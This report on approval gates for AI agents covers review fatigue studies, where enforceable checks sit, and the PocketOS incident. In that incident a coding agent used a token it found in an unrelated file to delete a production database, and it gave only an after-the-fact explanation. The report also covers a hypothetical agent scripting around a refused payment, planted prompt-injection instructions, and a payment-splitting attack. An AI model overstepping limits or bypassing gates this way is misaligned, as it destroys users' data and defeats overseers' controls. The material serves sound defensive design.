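All 83 requests have the same cause, and no reviewer can fix it by examining the payments. The gate should group the requests and send one message to the engineer responsible for the ledger. Once the ledger is working again, the gate can evaluate all the calls automatically. If 2% still need a person, that leaves one or two reviews instead of 83.

Grouping requests by cause is different from approving them as a group. A button that approved all 83 would be quick, but the reviewer would be approving payments they had not read.

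Pausing the agents also limits the backlog. If each agent stops at its first suspended call, 50 agents can produce at most 50 requests. Reviewing them would still take two and a half hours, so pausing works best with grouping. The gate can also cap each agent's open requests so that one faulty or compromised agent doesn't fill the queue.

An agent can often do useful work without approval. It could draft the payment, as in Chen's list of safe alternatives, or go on reading invoices. If the alternative is good enough, the company may not need to ask anyone until the end of the day, when one person can review the drafts.

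The remaining way to shorten the queue is to stop asking unnecessary questions. Many products offer an "Always allow" button for this, but it can grant far more access than the user intended. ConLeash, described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), limits each such permission to a boundary, such as a particular folder, and doesn't prompt the user about later requests within it. In a study with 16 users, the ordinary "Always allow" button gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

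Reducing approval prompts can also weaken security. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes an attack that splits a large payment into small ones that need no approval. The attack succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. A company that raises its approval threshold for payments therefore has to keep enforcing its daily budget. With suitable rules, prompts can be quite infrequent. On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, the designs that tied an approval to an exact effect asked an average of 0.75 times per task.

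### How carefully people review

The queueing model uses a fixed three minutes per review, however long the queue is. Real reviewers speed up as the queue grows. They skim, stop opening attachments and eventually approve whatever appears. The queue may then keep moving even though the reviews have become almost worthless.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request after seeing many similar ones. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, even when there is evidence against it. The two can occur together, but they have different remedies. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but a person who trusts the agent too much may approve a bad request even if it is the only one that day.

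Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

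In *Options, Not Clicks*, only 3 of the 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always allow" just to get rid of them. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers is more worrying, because the commands they missed were clearly dangerous.

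*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The reports can't show how often careless approval causes damage, because people don't report careless approvals that turn out fine.

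### Whether better prompts help

 To test how much the prompt itself matters, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 simulated requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
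| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so they had little time to get tired. They still approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, so a lack of information is enough to cause bad approvals. The last design did better than the log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Both designs let through 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

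Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, whereas a company's reviewer might see one bad payment in hundreds. People who rarely find anything wrong probably look less carefully, so real reviewers may do worse with the same prompt. The better prompts also took about twice as long to read as the short description, and the company has to account for that extra time when it works out how many reviewers it needs.

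### Whether fewer prompts help

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed each action themselves. For a second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

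The people who set rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Those who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already made the important decisions, but the study didn't test this. Yan also added participants to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

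Fewer prompts therefore don't guarantee better decisions. The "never" rules did block all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, without relying on anyone's attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* uses a simulation of fatigue to reach a compatible conclusion, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The simulation assumed how quickly people tire, so it can't show how large the benefit would be.

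### What official guidance asks

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guide on 1 May 2026. The guide recommends that agents "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios", which restates the rule for unknown results. It also recommends requiring human approval at certain points in an agent's work and having ways to interrupt the agent and reverse its actions. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

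According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guide calls for human approval where mistakes are costly, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means sending data out of the organization's network, which could include every web search, so a company has to work out which outgoing data could do harm. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice that keeps human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

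Article 14 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and an agent that only pays invoices would probably not be high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

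### How often to ask

Some people argue that approvals should be rare because attention is limited and constant prompts teach users to click without reading. Others argue that a person should approve every consequential action because some mistakes are too serious to leave to software. The two views conflict only if a company counts too many actions as consequential.

The payment agent needs no approval to read an invoice or prepare a draft. It also needs none for a €200 payment that passes every check, because the company approved that kind of payment when it wrote the policy. A first payment to a new supplier should always need a person's approval, even if it is the tenth such payment that day. If the company already knows it would refuse an action, a "never" rule is more reliable than an approval prompt.

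The company can then estimate how many requests remain and how long a proper review takes. If 50 agents produce more requests than its reviewers can read, it should add reviewers, run fewer agents or narrow what the agents may attempt. Raising the threshold for approval is reasonable only if the company would accept the additional losses. Asking reviewers to work faster would clear the queue, but one of them might then approve the €200 invoice without checking for a hold.

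## Where the gate has to sit to be enforceable

Suppose finance confirms a fraud hold and the gate refuses the €200 invoice. The payment agent then runs a short script that logs in to the bank and sends the money anyway. The gate's checks and verdict were correct, but the company has still paid a suspected fraudster.

A check is a control only if it prevents the action even when the agent or its software ignores the verdict. Otherwise, it is advisory. A company can test this by setting the gate to refuse everything in a test copy of its systems, then trying to make a payment by every route open to the agent, including the command shell and any credentials the agent can read.

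A gate may be enforceable on some routes and not others. For example, it may control the payment tool completely but have no effect on a script. It may also constrain the model but not the harness. A model can't execute a tool call that the harness withholds, but a faulty or compromised harness can execute anything it has access to.

### Seven places for a check

| Location | Information available there | What gets around it | What the company has to trust | Does it hold if the agent's software ignores it? |
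|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The whole conversation | The model does something else | The model | No |
| Checking service the agent may consult | Whatever the agent sends | The agent doesn't ask, or disregards the reply | The model and the harness | No |
| Hook in the agent framework | The tool, its arguments and often the session | A program that an approved command starts | The harness and the machine it runs on | No, though it holds against the model alone |
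| Tool gateway | The tool, its arguments, the user and the task | A direct connection to the target | The gateway, and the network rules that close other routes | Yes, if no other route exists |
| Credential broker | The access requested and the stated purpose | Any credential the broker doesn't manage | The broker, and the target's checking of credentials | Yes, until it releases a credential |
| Target system's own interface | The operation and the target's own records | An older interface without the check, or administrator access | The target's operator | Yes |
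| Operating-system and network limits | Files, programs and addresses | Harmful use of a permitted file or address | The operating system, the sandbox and the network | Yes |

An instruction such as "never pay a supplier with a fraud hold" makes the model less likely to propose such a payment, but doesn't stop the payment if the model ignores the instruction. Even an accurate checking service can't prevent the payment if the model decides whether to call it and whether to follow its answer. If the harness instead calls the service before every payment and blocks any the service refuses, the service becomes the decision point of an enforceable gate.

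The Open Agent Passport runs as a hook, so it depends on the harness to call it faithfully. Even when the harness does, the hook checks only the command the agent proposes, so an approved script can still open its own connection to a bank.

A tool gateway is a separate service that tool calls have to pass through, so it can block unauthorized calls even if the harness is compromised. This works only if the gateway alone has the bank login.

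A credential broker stores the logins and releases one only after the gate has approved an action. If the broker gives the login to the agent, the agent can use it for anything the login permits until it expires. An agent given a login for a €200 payment could also use it to pay €20,000 unless the bank limits the amount. It is safer for the broker to attach the login to the approved request and send the request itself, much as a gateway would.

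Every route ends at the target, so a limit there applies to the agent, a script and a thief with a stolen password. For example, the bank could refuse any payment above €500 from this login. But the company can use only the controls the bank offers.

Operating-system and network limits can keep the agent from reading a password file or connecting to the bank. But once they allow connections to the bank's address, they can't block bad payments without also blocking good ones.

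### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

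The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

To do that, it needed an access token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that the company didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent then ran a shell command that sent Railway one request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took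 nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume.

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor had its own. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted some of these rules, admitted to breaking them, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such text afterwards from the conversation. One of the quoted rules prohibited guessing, which no program could enforce as written. Another prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a git command, so a gate that enforced this rule literally would have allowed it.

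In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the customer's token was valid, so the API treated the request like one from any other script. Deletions through Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already had a 48-hour delay during which the customer could undo them. The agent had used an older part of the API that lacked the delay.

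The two accounts differ on whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane complains that every Railway token has full access and can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be largely right, because the tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, but not in which operations they allow. A token for managing the production website's domains might therefore still have been able to delete production storage.

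Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard after the deletion, but that Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site.

### Whether the data came back

Crane wrote his account on the Saturday, by his count more than 30 hours after the deletion. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer, and customers were reconstructing their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported that significant gaps remained, and Techzine reported that nobody could fully recover the last few months of data.

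Later reports contradict this. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed the 30-minute figure, counting from when he and Crane connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all of it back.

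The founder and the provider agree that the data came back, so it probably did, and the reports of permanent loss are probably based on Crane's first post. The timing is less clear. Crane had written that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. That is hard to reconcile with a recovery that began as soon as Cooper found out. Either way, PocketOS's customers spent at least a Saturday without their recent bookings.

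### Which checks would have stopped the call

The written rules were in place but failed. A checking service would probably have failed too, since an agent that doesn't ask its user before acting may not ask a service either.

A hook on the shell tool could have stopped the command by permitting only a list of known commands, but one that looked for `rm -rf` would have missed it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop harmful shell commands, but doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned them on.

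A tool gateway would have helped only if the agent had no other way to reach Railway. Railway already had a similar server that offers agents a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only for calls that go through the server. An agent with a shell and a token can call the older interface directly, as this one did.

A credential broker would have had the same weakness. It could have refused to issue a token for deleting volumes, but the agent didn't need to request one because an old token was already on the disk. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply to critics who thought he had given the agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it". An agent has access to whatever it can reach, whether someone granted that access or the agent found it, so a company that installs a broker also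 has to find and cancel existing tokens.

A sandbox could have kept the agent from reading files outside its task, so that it never found the token. A network rule could have blocked connections to Railway, but if the agent had needed Railway for its staging work, the rule would have had to allow the address. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a format in which requests for different operations go to the same web address, with the operation named in the message body. With the message encrypted, a network filter couldn't have distinguished `volumeDelete` from a harmless query.

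The most dependable place for the gate was Railway's API. It would have rejected a deletion made with a token restricted to managing domains, however the agent had found that token. Requiring confirmation through a channel the agent couldn't use, as Crane now demands, would also have stopped the deletion. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, an executive at Keeper Security also calls the incident an access control failure, and although his company sells access control, the facts support him.

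Railway delays deletions instead of refusing them. Its notice *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announces that deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. The call still succeeds, but a mistaken deletion is no longer immediately final. This improvement doesn't depend on the model, the harness or the customer's rules.

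The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before it becomes permanent. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone for good on Sunday afternoon, and a company whose system gets little use at weekends might not find out in time. The delay is also useless if the agent can cut it short with the same token it used to delete the volume. And it protects only against volume deletion, so an agent with the database's password could still empty the tables.

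Such failures happen at large companies as well as small ones like PocketOS. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems without authorization.

### Why the meaning is far from the resource

The API was the best place to stop the deletion, but it had no record of the agent's task. The harness had the task, which concerned staging, and Railway presumably had a record of what the volume was for. Neither the harness nor Railway had both facts, and the deletion was obviously wrong only to someone who had both.

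The invoice shows how the meaning gets lost on the way:

| Place | What the payment looks like there |
|---|---|
| Harness | Pay invoice 2291 from supplier S-118, because the user asked for today's bills to go out |
| Tool gateway | Call `pay_invoice` for supplier S-118 with an amount of €200 |
| Bank | Transfer €200 from one account to another |
| Network | Send a few kilobytes of encrypted data to the bank |

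Each system passes on only what the next one needs. The bank can move the money without the purchase order, so it never receives one. Every payment from the account goes through the bank, but the bank can't check that the goods have arrived. That check has to run near the agent, where there are more ways to bypass it.

One remedy is to give the resource some of the task's context in a form it can enforce. For example, a token that works only in staging lets the API enforce that limit without needing the rest of the context. The other remedy is to check the same action in more than one place.

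### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, a network and security company, has published a design that uses both remedies. Silverlock argues in *The Agent Access Model* that an instruction in a prompt "is not a perimeter", because anyone who can influence the text an agent reads can persuade the agent to ignore it. The design puts enforcement in the harness, which can distinguish reads from updates, and in the network, which also covers programs the agent starts.

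Before a task begins, a person or an existing system has to have approved a template of what that kind of task may do. If *T* is the set of actions in the template, *U* the set that the initiating user may perform and *A* the set that the agent service may perform, the task can do at most

*C* = *T* ∩ *U* ∩ *A*,

less anything that the owners of the data or the company's own policy exclude. The agent gets a credential that expires with the task and works only together with a key that the harness holds. *C* can shrink during the task but never grow. This is stricter than Progent, which lets a person approve more permissions along the way. In Silverlock's design, more permissions require a new task.

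Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's nightly report with two company ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. The agent fetches the report, but the harness withholds it from the model. The harness and the network then remove the routes to the processor and its support desk, and the harness releases the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness blocks the attempt. The network would also block a direct connection to the support desk. The summary can contain only a status and totals, so the agent can't put the account history there either.

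The harness closes the routes before it releases the report because the agent could otherwise send the data out in between. Waiting for every confirmation prevents this, but then one unresponsive component holds up the whole task.

A valid credential doesn't prove that a request is the approved one. Silverlock points out that a common method for tying a token to a key covers the web address and the type of request but not its contents. With an interface like Railway's, the token therefore wouldn't be tied to the operation being requested. The harness has to finalize the complete request before the check and then execute exactly that request.

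The expiring credentials wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, because the stray token would have come from outside this scheme. The network rule would have helped if the task didn't need Railway. Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak through an approved destination an attacker has compromised, or along a path that neither layer covers. The paper describes an architecture but reports no tests of it, and Cloudflare sells the kind of platform that could run it.

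### The Kubernetes architecture

Podala Narasimha applies the same idea to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. It trusts the gateway, the policy engines, the identity provider and Kubernetes, but not the model, the agent's process or any code the agent writes.

In one scenario, an attacker plants an instruction in a log file for any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero, which would shut it down. A separate agent with read-only tools reads the log and passes on a summary as quoted data. If the main agent still proposes the change, the gateway refuses it. If the gateway is misconfigured, the Kubernetes API server, which processes every change to the cluster, rejects the change under its own rule against scaling to zero.

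The rule is in both the gateway and the API server because each has an advantage. The gateway has information about the user, task and session, so it can also send a doubtful change to a person. The API server has less context, but it receives the request even when an agent has stolen a token and bypassed the gateway.

However, the paper's sample rule for the API server applies only to accounts in the part of the cluster reserved for agents. In this architecture, agents can't contact the API server themselves, so tool servers make changes for them, using their own accounts in a different part of the cluster. The sample would catch a token stolen from an agent but miss a bad change that came through the misconfigured gateway, which is the case in the scenario. Elsewhere, the paper calls for rules that also match the tool servers' accounts, which would solve the problem, but an engineer who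 copied only the sample would have a second layer that did nothing on the normal route. The sample also covers only two kinds of running workload and no storage, so it would leave a deletion like the one at PocketOS to the cluster's ordinary permissions.

Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the layers above each enforcement point and confirming that the point prevents the harm on its own, a test that should find such gaps. Nobody has reported results from this test yet, and the paper has no measurements of attacks stopped or time lost. Its claim that at least two layers address every threat is the author's own assessment.

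Layers also fail together if they share a mistake. If the gateway and the bank both take the payment limit from a file where somebody typed €5,000 instead of €500, both will allow a €4,000 payment. If each has its own copy, the copies can become inconsistent, and one may reject a payment that the other allows. Silverlock accepts a shared source for the policy but requires everything to stop when that source is unavailable, which protects against an outage but not against the typing error.

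### What the protocol takes for granted

Saha states explicitly that the Agent Action Decision Protocol's guarantees hold only where the decision point and the enforcement points trust one another and communicate over a secure channel. The decision point relies on the enforcement point to describe accurately the action it will perform, and then to perform only that action. The protocol does not defend against an enforcement point that requests a permit for €200 and pays €20,000, because that enforcement point already has the means to pay.

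Following the protocol doesn't by itself make a gate enforceable. A company could comply fully and still put the enforcement point in a few lines of code inside the payment agent's own program. If the agent can edit that program, it can bypass the gate's verdicts.

The draft also requires that every path to a governed action be supervised, and recommends that companies verify this because the protocol cannot detect an unsupervised path. At PocketOS, the decision point would never have received a request about the volume, so its log would have shown nothing wrong.

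A gateway that decrypts the messages between the two points could substitute another action, because the current draft lets whoever holds a permit use it. Saha plans signed permits that contain a fingerprint of the exact action and name the enforcement point that may use them. These would protect against tampering by the gateway, but they wouldn't stop an enforcement point from ignoring them.

### The case for a gate that only logs

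An advisory gate can still be useful for a trial run, in which it evaluates every real action and records its verdict but blocks nothing. A company that enforces a strict gate without a trial may block so many payments that it switches the gate off for good. On one of its two platforms, AGATE could only record calls. In Kubernetes, an administrator can set the same rule either to deny a request or only to log the violation.

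In a "dry run" under Saha's protocol, the enforcement point may simulate the action but must not perform it. This lets the agent rehearse the action, whereas a trial run tests the gate.

The main thing a trial can measure is false refusals, meaning legitimate actions that the gate would have stopped. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 payments during the trial, of which 10 are bad, and the gate would have refused 30:

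| | Gate would refuse | Gate would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments (1,990) | 22 | 1,968 |
| Bad payments (10) | 8 | 2 |

The false-refusal rate is 1.1% (22 of 1,990), but 73% of the refusals (22 of 30) would be wrong, and the finance team would notice the second figure. The two bad payments that the gate would allow don't appear among the refusals. To find them, somebody has to check a sample of the payments that passed or wait for a complaint.

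If the gate makes no false refusals in a trial of *n* legitimate payments, the true false-refusal rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 payments, that upper limit is 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 payments without a false refusal, which takes 60 working days at 50 a day. The real uncertainty is probably larger because payments resemble each other.

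Letting refused actions run distorts the results too. Suppose the gate has a limit of €500 per payment and €1,000 per day, and the agent makes payments of €600, €300 and €300 on one day. In the trial, the gate marks the first payment as refused, but the bank pays it anyway. The third payment then brings the day's total to €1,200, so the gate marks that one as refused too. Real blocking would have stopped the €600 payment and let both €300 payments through, so the trial records two refusals instead of one. It also can't show what the agent does after a refusal, such as giving up, proposing something sensible or looking for another token.

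### What to establish before blocking

Before the gate starts to block payments, the company should have evidence on five points:

- **Routes:** Every payment on the bank statement matches a verdict in the gate's log. A payment without one went around the gate.
- **False refusals:** Somebody has reviewed the refusals from a period that includes a month end, and the company can live with those it couldn't fix.
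- **Bad payments:** The gate has caught test cases planted by someone who didn't write its rules.
- **Failures:** In a test copy, payments stop when the gate crashes or loses a source.
- **Workload:** The reviewers can handle as many escalations as the trial produced.

The comparison with the bank statement is probably the most valuable check, because the gate's own log has no record of anything that never reached the gate. The comparison won't find a route that nobody has used yet, so the company also needs to set the gate to refuse everything and then try each route.

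The company could make the switch in stages. It could start by blocking payments to unlisted suppliers, where the trial had few false refusals, and leave the check on duplicate invoices in trial mode until it works better.

Trial mode is the wrong way to start for actions that nobody can undo. A gate at PocketOS that only logged would have logged the deletion as forbidden, but the volume would still have been gone. Legitimate deletions of a production database are so rare that refusing them all, or sending each to a person, disrupts very little work. It makes sense to block such actions from the first day and loosen the rule later if it gets in the way.

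Podala Narasimha recommends that agents in production start by only reading and proposing changes. The company then allows more types of action, one at a time, as evidence accumulates. With this approach, mistakes in the early rules cause inconvenience instead of data loss. Silverlock suggests starting with one agent that has a narrow job, then using its activity log to adjust the permissions for future tasks. A permission that many successful runs never used is a candidate for removal, though it may exist for a rare emergency. A refusal that keeps coinciding with failed work may mean the rules are too tight. Repeated refusals alone are poor evidence of that, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

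During the trial, the company must not report the gate's verdicts as if they had been enforced. If a monthly report says the gate "denied" 30 payments, most readers will assume the payments were not made. An auditor might then accept the gate as a safeguard, or a manager might raise the agent's limit at the bank because the gate seems to be working. Each log entry should therefore record the verdict, whether the gate was blocking at the time, and what happened to the payment, as in "would have denied, trial mode, paid".

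After the switch, the same applies to any route the gate doesn't cover. PocketOS had explicit safety rules and a leading model, which Crane writes was the setup vendors recommend. He now describes such rules as "advisory, not enforcing". Before 24 April, the only barrier between the agent and the volume was a token in a file.
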